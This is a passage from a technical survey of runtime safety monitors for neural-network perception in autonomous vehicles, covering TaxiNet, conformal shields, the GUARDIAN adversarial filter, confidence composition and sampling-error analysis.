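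No such result exists yet for an imperfect network. Even if misses were independent and 95% of the sets contained the true state, every set in a run of thirty moves would contain it only 21% of the time. If 99.5% of the sets contained it, the figure would be 86%. These are not hazard probabilities, because a miss does not always cause an accident, but they show how quickly a guarantee for one image weakens over a run.

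Calibration is a further difficulty because the researchers took their images by placing a robot at random positions, whereas a shielded robot visits some positions more often than others. Even the guarantee for a single move would need calibration images from the positions the shielded system visits. Scarbro and colleagues suggest alternating between running the system and recalibrating it, but have not tested this.

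### Fewer crashes, more stops

The researchers tested the shield on a simulated wheeled robot that followed a taxiway's centre line. They used the five positions and three headings of the TaxiNet model, but gave each command a 10% chance of producing a movement other than the one commanded. They measured how often the network produced each set in each true state, put these frequencies into PRISM and calculated the outcome of runs of up to 30 moves. The comparison system had a shield that treated the network's single estimate as correct.

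The sets generally made crashes less likely. With 95% coverage, the robot seldom got stuck, and it completed more runs than the comparison system. With 99% or 99.5% coverage, crashes were even rarer, but the sets were so large that the robot was very likely to get stuck, and it completed fewer runs than that system. Part of the drop in crashes occurred only because getting stuck ends the run, as an abort does in the TaxiNet model.

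A shield for every possible set of states would also be large, since fifteen states have 32,767 non-empty subsets. Developers can instead compute the allowed commands only for the sets that occur in operation.

### Bounding what an attacker could do

Conformal prediction gives no protection against an attacker who alters the images, because altered images do not come from the calibration distribution. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, address this case with a filter that assumes a limit on the attack instead of a probability. At each step, the filter works as follows:

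1. Assume that an attacker has changed each input value by at most $\varepsilon$.
2. Use a network verification tool to bound every estimate that the network could give for images within that distance.
3. Widen the bounds by the largest error that the network makes on unaltered images. The result is a box, $\bar{X}$, that must contain the true state.
4. Test whether the planned command is safe from every state in the box, and replace it if it is not.

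Suppose the network estimates that an aircraft is 6 metres right of the centre line. Verification shows that the estimate for nearby images could range from 4.5 to 7 metres, and the network's own error never exceeds 0.5 metres. The aircraft is then between 4 and 7.5 metres right of the line, and the filter tests the planned command for that whole range.

This suits an estimate in metres better than an ordinary local robustness check, because the estimate can change as long as the planned command stays safe.

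The fourth step uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method that treats control as a contest between the commands and the worst possible disturbances. Before deployment, it computes a value $V(x)$ for each state. If $V(x)$ is at least zero, some choice of commands can keep the vehicle safe whatever the disturbances do. During operation, the filter computes the worst value that could follow the planned command $u$:

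$$\Phi(\bar{X},u)=\min_{s\in\bar{X},\,d} V(f(s,u,d))$$

Here $d$ is a disturbance, such as wind, and $f$ gives the next state. If $\Phi$ is at least zero, the filter allows the command. Otherwise, it chooses the command with the highest $\Phi$.

Rober and colleagues prove that a vehicle that starts in the safe set stays in it if two further conditions hold. Near the edge of the safe set, steering in one direction must be safe for all the states under consideration. The box must also be small enough for the filter to determine which edge the vehicle might cross. For example, if an aircraft could be close to either side of the taxiway, no single steering command would be safe in both cases. Developers can check the first condition in advance, but the system must check the second during operation. The proof covers vehicles with a single control input, such as a steering angle.

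The guarantee also depends on an assumed maximum error for the network. Rober and colleagues propose establishing it by calibration after training, but a finite set of test images shows only the largest error among those images. TaxiNet's average heading error is nearly 8 degrees, so a maximum that covered its worst errors could make the box too large to be useful.

### GUARDIAN's experiments and costs

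The main test simulated an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second on a runway that extends 10 metres either side of the centre line. The network used greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels. An attack that changed each input value by up to 0.021 drove the unprotected aircraft off the runway, but the aircraft with GUARDIAN stayed on it. For a short stretch, the box of possible positions extended beyond the runway's edge, and the filter commanded the sharpest available right turn, which moved every position in the box in a safe direction.

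The researchers also simulated 100,000 paths the aircraft could have taken, given the bounds on its state, and all stayed on the runway. The paths vary in starting state and disturbances, but they all come from one attacked run, so they provide little evidence of how the filter handles other attacks.

Each step took about 0.032 seconds, which fits within the 0.1 seconds between commands. In a second test, a vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. An ordinary reachability filter that assumed the estimate was correct let some runs leave the safe area, while GUARDIAN kept every run inside. GUARDIAN intervened more strongly in places where the attack could distort the estimate more. The network in this test was smaller, and each step took 0.004 seconds.

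Rober and colleagues also compared GUARDIAN with three filters based on control barrier functions, which limit how a system may approach the edge of its safe set. In a one-dimensional example, two of these filters were more restrictive than GUARDIAN and the third let the system leave the safe set. When the researchers doubled the disturbance, all three performed worse, but GUARDIAN still kept the system safe.

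The computation needed to find $V$ in advance grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so the method suits a taxiing aircraft better than a machine with many moving parts. Verification time during operation grows more slowly with network size. TaxiNet's full images are far larger than those in the test, and the experiments do not show whether the bounds would still be tight enough on them.

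### Combining confidence in several assumptions

Every guarantee in this section depends on assumptions about the vehicle, its sensors and its surroundings. Another kind of monitor estimates whether those assumptions still hold. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose this approach for an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline and avoids obstacles. Engineers prove the vehicle safe under stated assumptions, build a monitor for each assumption, and combine the monitors' outputs into a single measure of confidence that the proof still applies.

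Some assumptions always matter, such as the assumption that the vehicle responds to commands as the model predicts. Others matter only in certain situations. If the vehicle has detected an obstacle, the obstacle must be real and the measured distance accurate. If it has detected nothing, it must not have missed an obstacle. The published logical formula swaps the assumptions about false and missed detections, although the accompanying text states them correctly.

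The combined confidence is meant as a lower bound on the probability of safety. If all the assumptions hold, the proof guarantees safety, but a vehicle can also stay safe after an assumption fails.

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, developed and tested ways to combine the confidence levels of two monitors. Suppose one gives 90% confidence that the vehicle is in a state for which the proof works, and the other gives 80% confidence that it is moving as modelled. If the assumptions are independent, the probability that both hold is the product, 72%. A simple average gives 85%, which is too high because the probability that both hold cannot exceed the lower of the two, 80%. If the same cause tends to break both assumptions, the product is too low, which is a safer error than being too high.

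In the underwater test, the vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from the pipeline for the next 30 seconds. The researchers simulated 194 runs, in some of which a fin got stuck. The table shows how well each method separated safe from unsafe outcomes (AUROC) and how far its confidence was from the actual frequency of safe outcomes, on average:

| Method | AUROC | Average calibration error |
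|---|---|---|
| Monitor of the vehicle's state | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Monitor of its movement | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Product of the two | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Weighted average | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Logistic regression on both | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Bayesian combination | 0.92 | 0.14 |

The product was only slightly better than the state monitor alone. The Bayesian combination separated the outcomes best, but it needs data in which both monitors run together, so teams cannot develop the monitors separately. In a second test, where an underpowered car had to climb a hill, the product had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.70 for the better monitor alone.

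Ruchkin and colleagues also prove a limit on the product's average calibration error. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the largest calibration errors of the two monitors, $M_1$ and $M_2$, the limit is

$$\max\left[4e_1e_2,\ \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(M_1)\,\mathrm{Var}(M_2)} + e_1 + e_2 + e_1e_2\right]$$

The limit is useful only when the monitors are well calibrated. In the underwater test, the largest measured errors were 0.41 and 0.32, which put the limit above 0.85, although the product's measured error was only 0.11. The researchers suggest using such confidence as an early warning rather than to make the final decision about safety.

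### Rules from simulation for centre-line tracking

A monitor can also use rules that engineers write themselves, with thresholds based on simulations. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu designed one for an aircraft that uses a camera to follow a centre line. Their design combines two existing tools. SYSAI analyses the system during development, and R2U2 checks rules during operation.

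SYSAI runs the aircraft in a flight simulator and builds a statistical model of when the aircraft succeeds. It chooses new simulations near the boundary between success and failure, where they are most informative. In one analysis, about half of the runs stayed within 40 feet (12 metres) of the centre line, and starting to the left of the line worked better than starting to the right. Performance was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m., because earlier images were too dark and later ones contained the aircraft's shadow.

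Engineers use these results to write time-based rules for R2U2. One rule tolerates an out-of-range heading estimate if it lasts less than 2 seconds. Another raises an alarm if the heading error exceeds 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. When R2U2 detects a serious violation, a switch disconnects the network and activates a fallback, such as dead reckoning or stopping the aircraft and calling a remote operator.

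Engineers still have to check such rules against the vehicle's movement. At 5 metres per second, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees off course drifts 8.7 metres sideways in 10 seconds. On TaxiNet's taxiway, where the limit is 8 metres, the alarm could come after the aircraft had left the pavement.

SYSAI is especially useful for faults that matter only in some circumstances. In a test by He and colleagues, a black square on the camera image represented dirt or an insect on the lens. In many places the square made no difference, but it was risky near the horizon and close to the front wheel. The monitor therefore weighs each obstruction by its location instead of shutting down the network whenever it detects one. The researchers do not prove that the system is safe or measure how often the monitor would intervene.

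### How these guards compare with checks on the network

| Guard | What developers need | What it guarantees | How often it intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet's neuron rules | Labelled images and access to neuron values | Nothing for a single image; a measured average benefit | Rejects 17.9% of images |
| Assumption monitor | A known start and an exact model of controller and movement | No violation in the model, whatever the network reports | Aborts in 49% of ten-move runs with three positions |
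| Conformal shield | A probabilistic movement model and calibration images | A set that contains the true state with a chosen average probability | Seldom stuck at 95% coverage, very often at 99% or more |
| GUARDIAN | A movement model and limits on attacks, network errors and disturbances | No violation if the limits and both conditions hold | Not measured |
| Combined confidence | A safety proof and a calibrated monitor for each assumption | A limit on average calibration error | Depends on the chosen threshold |
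| SYSAI with R2U2 | A simulator and written rules | No formal guarantee | Not measured |

The stronger guarantees require more knowledge about the vehicle. A check on the network needs no model of how the vehicle moves, so developers can use it with any controller, but they have to measure it again whenever they retrain the network. The assumption monitor does not depend on the network, so it remains valid after retraining, but developers have to generate it again if they change the controller.

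The intervention rates in the table are not directly comparable, because the interventions have different consequences. TaxiNet's neuron rules usually make the camera take another picture, while the assumption monitor ends the run.

A system could use both the neuron rules and the assumption monitor. In the five-position model, the neuron rules cut the total hazard over ten moves from 17.5% to 9.1%. If the reports that passed then went to the assumption monitor, it would stop the remaining violations, as long as the aircraft moved as the model predicts. It would abort in 9.1% of runs, compared with 17.5% without the rules.

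## Sampling error and changing conditions

In the TaxiNet model, the probability of a heading violation within two moves is 0.98% without the guard and 0.43% with it. Both figures are based on counts from 11,108 images, and another 11,108 images of the same taxiways would have given slightly different figures. This sampling error is fairly easy to calculate, but it is much harder to estimate how accurate the figures remain when the light, the weather or the airport changes.

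### An interval for one entry

Most of the two-move hazard involves one error, in which TaxiNet reports an aircraft pointing right as pointing left. It made this error on 211 of 1,972 images, or 10.7%. Suppose the true probability is $p$ and the $n$ images are independent. The observed share $\hat p$ then varies around $p$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and about 95% of the time it lands within 1.96 standard deviations. This gives an approximate 95% interval for $p$:

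$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = 0.107 \pm 0.014$$

The true probability is plausibly between 9.3% and 12.1%. TaxiNet made the error on 76 of the 1,596 images that passed the guard, which gives an interval of 3.7% to 5.8%.

The formula assumes that the images are independent, and Păsăreanu and colleagues make the same assumption, but frames from one taxiing run can be nearly identical. If the images came in groups of ten near-copies, the 1,972 images would give about as much information as 197 independent ones, and the margin would grow from 1.4 to 4.3 percentage points.

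Filtering also reduces the amount of data, because the table for accepted images leaves out the rejected ones. The number of far-left images drops from 398 to 330. TaxiNet reported the position correctly for 25% of all far-left images and 30% of the accepted ones, with margins of 4 and 5 points. The overlap between these intervals doesn't show that the guard has no effect, because the accepted images are part of the full set. The right comparison is between accepted and rejected images. TaxiNet was correct on 100 of the 330 accepted images and 1 of the 68 rejected ones, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

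### Errors that never occurred

TaxiNet did not report "right" for any of the 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing left, so the model gives this error a probability of zero. A rare error could easily have been missed. If its true probability is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent images is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

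The bound is 0.14% for 2,101 images and 0.9% for an error that never occurred in the 330 accepted far-left images. Showing that an error is rarer than one in a million would take about three million images without that error.

Whether missing reports matter depends on the route to an accident. With the guard, a heading violation through two wrong left turns has a probability of zero in the model. If the missing reports were as common as their upper bounds allow, the probability would be about 0.007%, which is small compared with the total of 0.43%.

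### Carrying intervals through the Markov chain

An interval for one error does not give an interval for the hazard, which depends on many errors at once. Păsăreanu and colleagues used FACT, a probabilistic model checker that computes confidence intervals. Its inputs are the Markov chain with letters in place of the estimated probabilities, the counts behind each estimate, a safety query and a confidence level. It works in two stages:

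1. Derive an algebraic expression for the hazard in terms of the unknown probabilities.
2. Compute intervals that hold for all the unknown probabilities together, then find the lowest and highest values of the expression within them.

The main route to a heading violation is short enough to follow by hand. Let $x$ be the probability that TaxiNet reports a straight aircraft as pointing left, and $z$ the probability that it reports an aircraft pointing right as pointing left. Without the guard, the route's probability is $0.842x \times 0.339z$, where the two numbers are the probabilities of a "centre" report on each move. With the guard, it is $0.909x \times 0.369z$. If $x$ and $z$ each have a 97.5% interval, both intervals are correct at least 95% of the time. Treating the position probabilities as exact gives these ranges:

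| | No guard | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 29.2–31.6% | 23.8–26.4% |
| $z$ | 9.1–12.3% | 3.6–6.0% |
| Main route to a violation | 0.76–1.11% | 0.28–0.53% |

The ranges for the route do not overlap, so sampling error in these two entries does not explain the guard's benefit. Other causes remain possible, such as overlap between the mining and test images.

FACT's published intervals, at confidence levels from 95% to 99%, were also lower and narrower with the guard. The hand calculation suggests that they are narrower because the smaller probabilities narrow them more than the loss of data widens them. Relative to the estimate, however, the uncertainty is larger with the guard. The top of the guarded range is 1.9 times the bottom, compared with 1.5 times without the guard.

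### Where FACT ran out

The researchers could not get past $N = 4$, or three moves, within two hours. As the run gets longer, the expression grows quickly and the optimisation in the second stage becomes harder. A newer tool might have scaled better, but they found it too immature to use. The ten-move hazards of 4.5% and 4.6% for the guarded aircraft therefore have no published intervals.

The analysis reached $N = 4$ only by leaving out every error that never occurred in the data. FACT produced results with these errors included in only one case, heading violations without the guard at $N = 3$. It took 140.7 seconds with the errors and 5.8 seconds without them. The intervals were almost the same, so the researchers dropped the unobserved errors from the rest of the analysis.

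FACT also gave irregular intervals for the probability of an abort, which is around one in a million. A 99% interval should contain the 95% interval, but these intervals did not widen steadily as the confidence level rose. Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect that the optimiser cannot handle such small numbers. The intervals may still be valid, since some could be wider than necessary.

The published input for the guard lists 7,496 passes and 1,629 failures, which add up to 9,125, but the text gives 9,125 passes and 1,983 failures. Since 7,496 is 82.1% of 9,125, somebody probably applied the 82.1% pass rate twice. This doesn't change the estimated pass rate, but the smaller total makes its interval about 10% too wide.

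### When the probability varies within a band

FACT's intervals account for limited data, but not for differences between positions in the same band. In the braking experiment described earlier, a margin for sampling error was enough only when the distance bands were narrow. The conservative perception models of Cleaveland and colleagues widen the range for each band twice.

The first widening uses a Clopper–Pearson interval, which is based on exact binomial probabilities instead of the approximation above. All the bands have to be correct at the same time, so each one needs a higher confidence level. To keep the overall chance of error to at most $\alpha$ across $k$ bands, each band can have an error probability of at most $\alpha/k$. With 40 bands and 95% overall confidence, each interval needs 99.875% confidence, which makes it about 1.6 times as wide as an ordinary 95% interval.

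The second widening covers change inside the band. In one test, the researchers replaced the network with a simulated detector whose true probability of detection at distance $d$ metres was

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{0.1(d-35)}}$$

This is 62% at 30 metres and 38% at 40 metres. A band covering that whole range therefore needs an extra 24 percentage points on each side, while a one-metre band around 35 metres needs 2.5. But narrower bands contain fewer images, so their sampling intervals are wider.

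A model checker then searches the ranges for the combination of values that makes the car least safe. With the simulated detector, the predictions contained the true rate of safe runs at every band width, and 70% of the second widening would have been enough to contain it.

The guarantee holds only if the fitted curve changes at least as much within each band as the real detection probability does. A smooth curve could miss a sudden drop, for instance where a reflection hides the obstacle at one distance. Cleaveland and colleagues state this condition as an assumption and leave its theoretical study to later work.

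### A separate table for each condition

All the intervals so far are valid only if the test images come from the same distribution as the images in operation. Adding more images from a different distribution does not fix this problem. Most of the pooled TaxiNet images appear to be dark, and Watson and colleagues found that heading accuracy was 53.87% on dark images and 91.25% on bright ones. If 30% of the test images had been dark, the overall accuracy would have been 80% instead of 70%. Both figures would have had narrow intervals, but neither would be a good estimate of accuracy when taxiing at night.

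Their remedy is to build one perception abstraction per condition. A scenario is a condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, such as 20 steps of bright light. They summarise each scenario with a table $A$ and a list $b$. The entry $A(s,s')$ is the probability that an aircraft starting in state $s$ ends in state $s'$ without an accident, and $b(s)$ is the probability of an accident on the way. Two scenarios in a row have the summary

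$$A = A_1A_2, \qquad b = b_1 + A_1b_2$$

The second formula adds the probability of an accident in the first scenario to the probability of completing that scenario without one and then having an accident in the second. Computing the TaxiNet summaries took 80 seconds, and chaining them in any order then took almost no time.

The order turns out to matter. These are the highest hazards over 40 steps when the aircraft has at least a 90% probability of starting in the stated position:

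| Lighting | Centred and straight | Near the centre, any heading | Far right, any heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 57.0% | 45.5% |

An aircraft that starts near the centre but badly aligned does better when the bright period comes first, probably because the network can straighten the aircraft before starting to misread the images. A pooled table cannot show this because it mixes the two kinds of light at every step.

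Watson and colleagues also modelled a small race car from the F1Tenth competition, which steers by laser distance measurements. The changing conditions were left turns, right turns and straight segments of track, and a run failed if the car hit a wall or took too long over a segment. When the car had at least a 90% probability of starting well aligned, its failure probability was zero on four straights, at most 6.9% on four right turns and 33.8% on four left turns. A right turn, two straights and a left turn gave 51.4%, so the car handled a clockwise loop much better than a mixed track. The model assumes that the controller always has correct information about which kind of segment the car is on.

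### When nobody knows the order

Developers can't list every sequence of light and shade that an aircraft will meet. Watson and colleagues therefore prove a bound for any order, which needs a condition on the aircraft's starting probabilities that survives each scenario. If the condition holds at the start, the accident probability in the next scenario must be at most $\varepsilon$, and the condition must hold again afterwards for the runs without an accident. Over $k$ scenarios, the hazard is then at most

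$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

The paper's worked example has two safe states, with accident probabilities of 20% and 10% per scenario. The condition is that neither state has a probability above 70%. The worst permitted start puts 70% on the more dangerous state, which gives an accident probability of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 17%. The paper gives a bound of 15%, which this start exceeds. The surviving runs then split 58% to 42%, so the condition still holds and the 17% bound also applies to the next scenario. Over two scenarios, the bound is 31% and the actual accident probability from this start is 30%.

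When TaxiNet runs only in bright light, the method uses $\varepsilon = 0.01$, so the hazard over ten scenarios (200 steps) is at most 9.6%. If each scenario may be bright or dark, the published value is $\varepsilon = 0.306$. The bound is then 52% for two scenarios and 84% for five, which mainly confirms that the system should not taxi in the dark.

The race car results are similar. Straight segments alone have a bound of zero for any length. Any mixture of straights and right turns has $\varepsilon = 0.13$, and adding left turns raises $\varepsilon$ to 0.74, which makes the bound useless after a segment or two. Watson and colleagues advise caution with the absolute figures from such simplified models and say the trends are more useful.

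Splitting the data also reintroduces sampling error, which this analysis does not account for. In the published extract for bright light, TaxiNet reported a centred aircraft pointing right as "centre, pointing left" only once in at least 262 images. An exact 95% interval for that error rate runs from about 0.01% to 2.1%. The bright-light hazard of 3.0% may therefore be quite sensitive to a few images. The method also covers only the listed conditions, so a wet taxiway at dusk needs its own table.

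### Checking whether the old model still fits

Instead of modelling every condition in advance, developers can take an existing model to a new place and test whether it still applies. Peper and colleagues combine this test with the safety calculation. Their method has three steps:

1. Use data from the original environment to give each perception probability an interval.
2. Compute the lowest probability of a safe run that these intervals allow.
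3. Collect labelled data in the new environment and estimate how likely its true probabilities are to lie inside the intervals.

The result is a nested statement, such as "there is a 70% probability that the old model covers the new environment, and if it does, at least 90% of runs are safe." Stating this is more honest than stating only the 90% figure, but it is a weaker claim.

The third step is Bayesian: it starts by treating all probabilities as equally plausible, then updates this belief with the new counts. For example, suppose 200 images from a new airport contain 30 cases of the TaxiNet error whose interval was 9.3% to 12.1%. The updated belief centres on about 15%, and the probability that the true value lies inside the old interval is about 9%. With 21 errors, almost exactly the old rate, that probability would still be only 48%, because 200 images are too few to locate the value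 so precisely. A low probability can therefore mean either that the environment has changed or only that data are scarce.

For this reason, Peper and colleagues use the median score across all states instead of the lowest, although the strict guarantee does not cover this use of the median. The median is less sensitive to states with few images, but it could stay high if the network became unreliable only near the edge of the taxiway.

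The researchers tested the method on a simulated agent that walked to a target using noisy estimates of the target's position. In four data sets from the original environment, the score was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments with a constant error added to the estimates, the score was always zero, and the agent's success rate had fallen to between 2.5% and 50.5%. The score separated the two groups perfectly, but the shifts were large. The researchers left out smaller shifts, for which developers would most need the test, because they could not be certain whether those environments fell outside the model.

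Wide intervals are more likely to cover a new environment, but they also allow for worse perception in the model, which lowers the level of safety the model checker can guarantee. The size of the bands matters even more. In one comparison, halving the width of each square from 1 unit to 0.5 raised the guaranteed probability of success from 3.6% to 99.98%. A poor guarantee may therefore reflect a coarse model rather than a dangerous system. The printed algorithm also computes intervals only for reports that occurred in the data, so it omits errors with a count of zero, as FACT did.

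### Repairing the system while it runs

A failed test tells developers that the model is out of date. The self-adaptive version of DeepDECS, in *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance*, goes on to replace it. The task is the same as in the original robot study. A monitor looks at the most recent 1,000 cases. If accuracy falls below 90%, or the robot misses its safety or time requirement, the system does the following:

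1. Retrain the network on a mixture of old data and recent mistakes.
2. Keep the new network only if it is right on at least 80% of a test set.
3. Build a new confusion matrix and search for a new controller.
4. Switch over to the new network and controller, which a second copy of the software has prepared while the first kept working.

The paper's example shows how an outdated model can overstate safety. The original controller had a predicted 93.5% probability of a collision-free trip. In the new conditions, the network classified 1,200 of 1,300 collision courses as safe, and the predicted probability for the same controller fell to 78.8%. The true probability could be even lower, because the model still assumed that 25% of cases were collision courses, while the share in the new data was 52%. Using 52% in the original study's formula gives about 58%.

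The main experiment covered about 150,000 simulated steps. The researchers trained the first network on inputs from one tiny region of the possible range, then exposed it either to the whole range or to a region that kept moving.

| Inputs and method | Accuracy | Collision-free trips | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole range, with repair | 85.9% | 90.5% | 11.9 s |
| Whole range, no repair | 68.6% | 78.6% | 11.8 s |
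| Whole range, random guesses | 50.1% | 81.2% | 14.3 s |
| Moving region, with repair | 80.2% | 91.3% | 12.0 s |
| Moving region, no repair | 70.6% | 82.5% | 11.8 s |
| Moving region, random guesses | 50.0% | 84.1% | 14.4 s |

Without repair, the robot was less safe than one that guessed at random, although its network was right far more often. The random robot waited more, as its longer trips show, and waiting is safe in this task. Repair raised the average above the required 90% in both experiments.

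These averages cover the whole run, including the periods before each repair, when the old controller was still in use. The system checked for changes only every 1,250 steps, so a sudden change could go unnoticed for some time. It also needs the true answer for recent cases. A simulator provides this automatically, but a taxiing aircraft would need a second source of position data, and a system with a reliable second source might need the network less.

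### The guard under new conditions

A guard is vulnerable to the same problem as the network, because developers measured its pass rate, coverage and false alarm rate on old images. TaxiNet's rules also compare neuron values with thresholds chosen to fit old images. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) states that, in general, calibrating run-time thresholds by testing provides empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee.

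A guard can keep the same coverage and still accept many wrong outputs if the network itself gets worse. If TaxiNet's guard kept its coverage of 34% and its false alarm rate of 11% in the dark, heading accuracy would rise from 54% to 61%, so nearly two in five accepted headings would still be wrong.

The coverage may not be constant either, because a pooled test can give a guard credit merely for recognising darkness. Imagine a guard that accepts every bright image and rejects 31% of dark images at random. On the pooled test set, it would compare with the published guard as follows:

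| | Published guard | Random rejection of dark images |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Heading coverage | 34.3% | 27.4% |
| False alarm rate | 10.8% | 13.7% |
| Heading accuracy after filtering | 76.0% | 73.5% |

Starting from 70.0% accuracy, the imaginary guard achieves more than half of the published gain. It would achieve nothing on a night-time run, because each rejected image would be followed by another dark one with the same chance of error. Nobody has published the real guard's results for bright and dark images separately, so it is unclear how much of its benefit comes from replacing dark images with bright ones. The images already exist, so the comparison would take little work.

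A falling pass rate can at least be detected during operation, because rejections can be counted without knowing the correct answers. If checks were independent and the pass rate fell from 82% to 50%, the probability of ten failures in a row would rise from 3 in 100 million to 1 in 1,000. A sudden run of rejections is therefore a useful warning that conditions have changed. But a steady pass rate is weak evidence that the network's outputs are still correct. The runway monitor that read a network's internal values caught only 6% of the errors after heavy noise made most of the outputs wrong.

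Zheng and colleagues recommend writing the conditions for reliable operation into a component's specification, including assumptions about distribution shift, and having the component report "unknown" when those conditions don't hold. For TaxiNet, a simple brightness test could block use of the network in lighting where the guard has no good track record, but it would catch only the changes its designers had thought of.

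### Weather and attackers

Darkness makes TaxiNet less accurate, but an attacker can search for the images that TaxiNet gets wrong. The 4.8% entry for reading a right heading as left is an average over the images that the camera happens to take. Somebody who controls the image only needs a misleading one to exist, and the accepted test images include 76. An attacker who could make the network report "centre, pointing left" twice in a row would break the heading limit in two moves with certainty, rather than with a probability of 0.43%.

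A larger test set would narrow the interval around the average, but the average is the wrong measure when an attacker chooses the images. The guard's pass rate offers little protection either, because the attacker can choose an image that passes and has up to nine more tries if the first one fails. Checks on overall statistics may not detect the attack, since two altered images among several hundred hardly change the pass rate.

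The bound for unknown orderings lies in between. It would hold even if an adversary chose when the light changed, as long as the images in each kind of light remained typical. Protecting against an adversary who chooses the images requires a different kind of guarantee, such as GUARDIAN's, which assumes a limit on how much each input can change.
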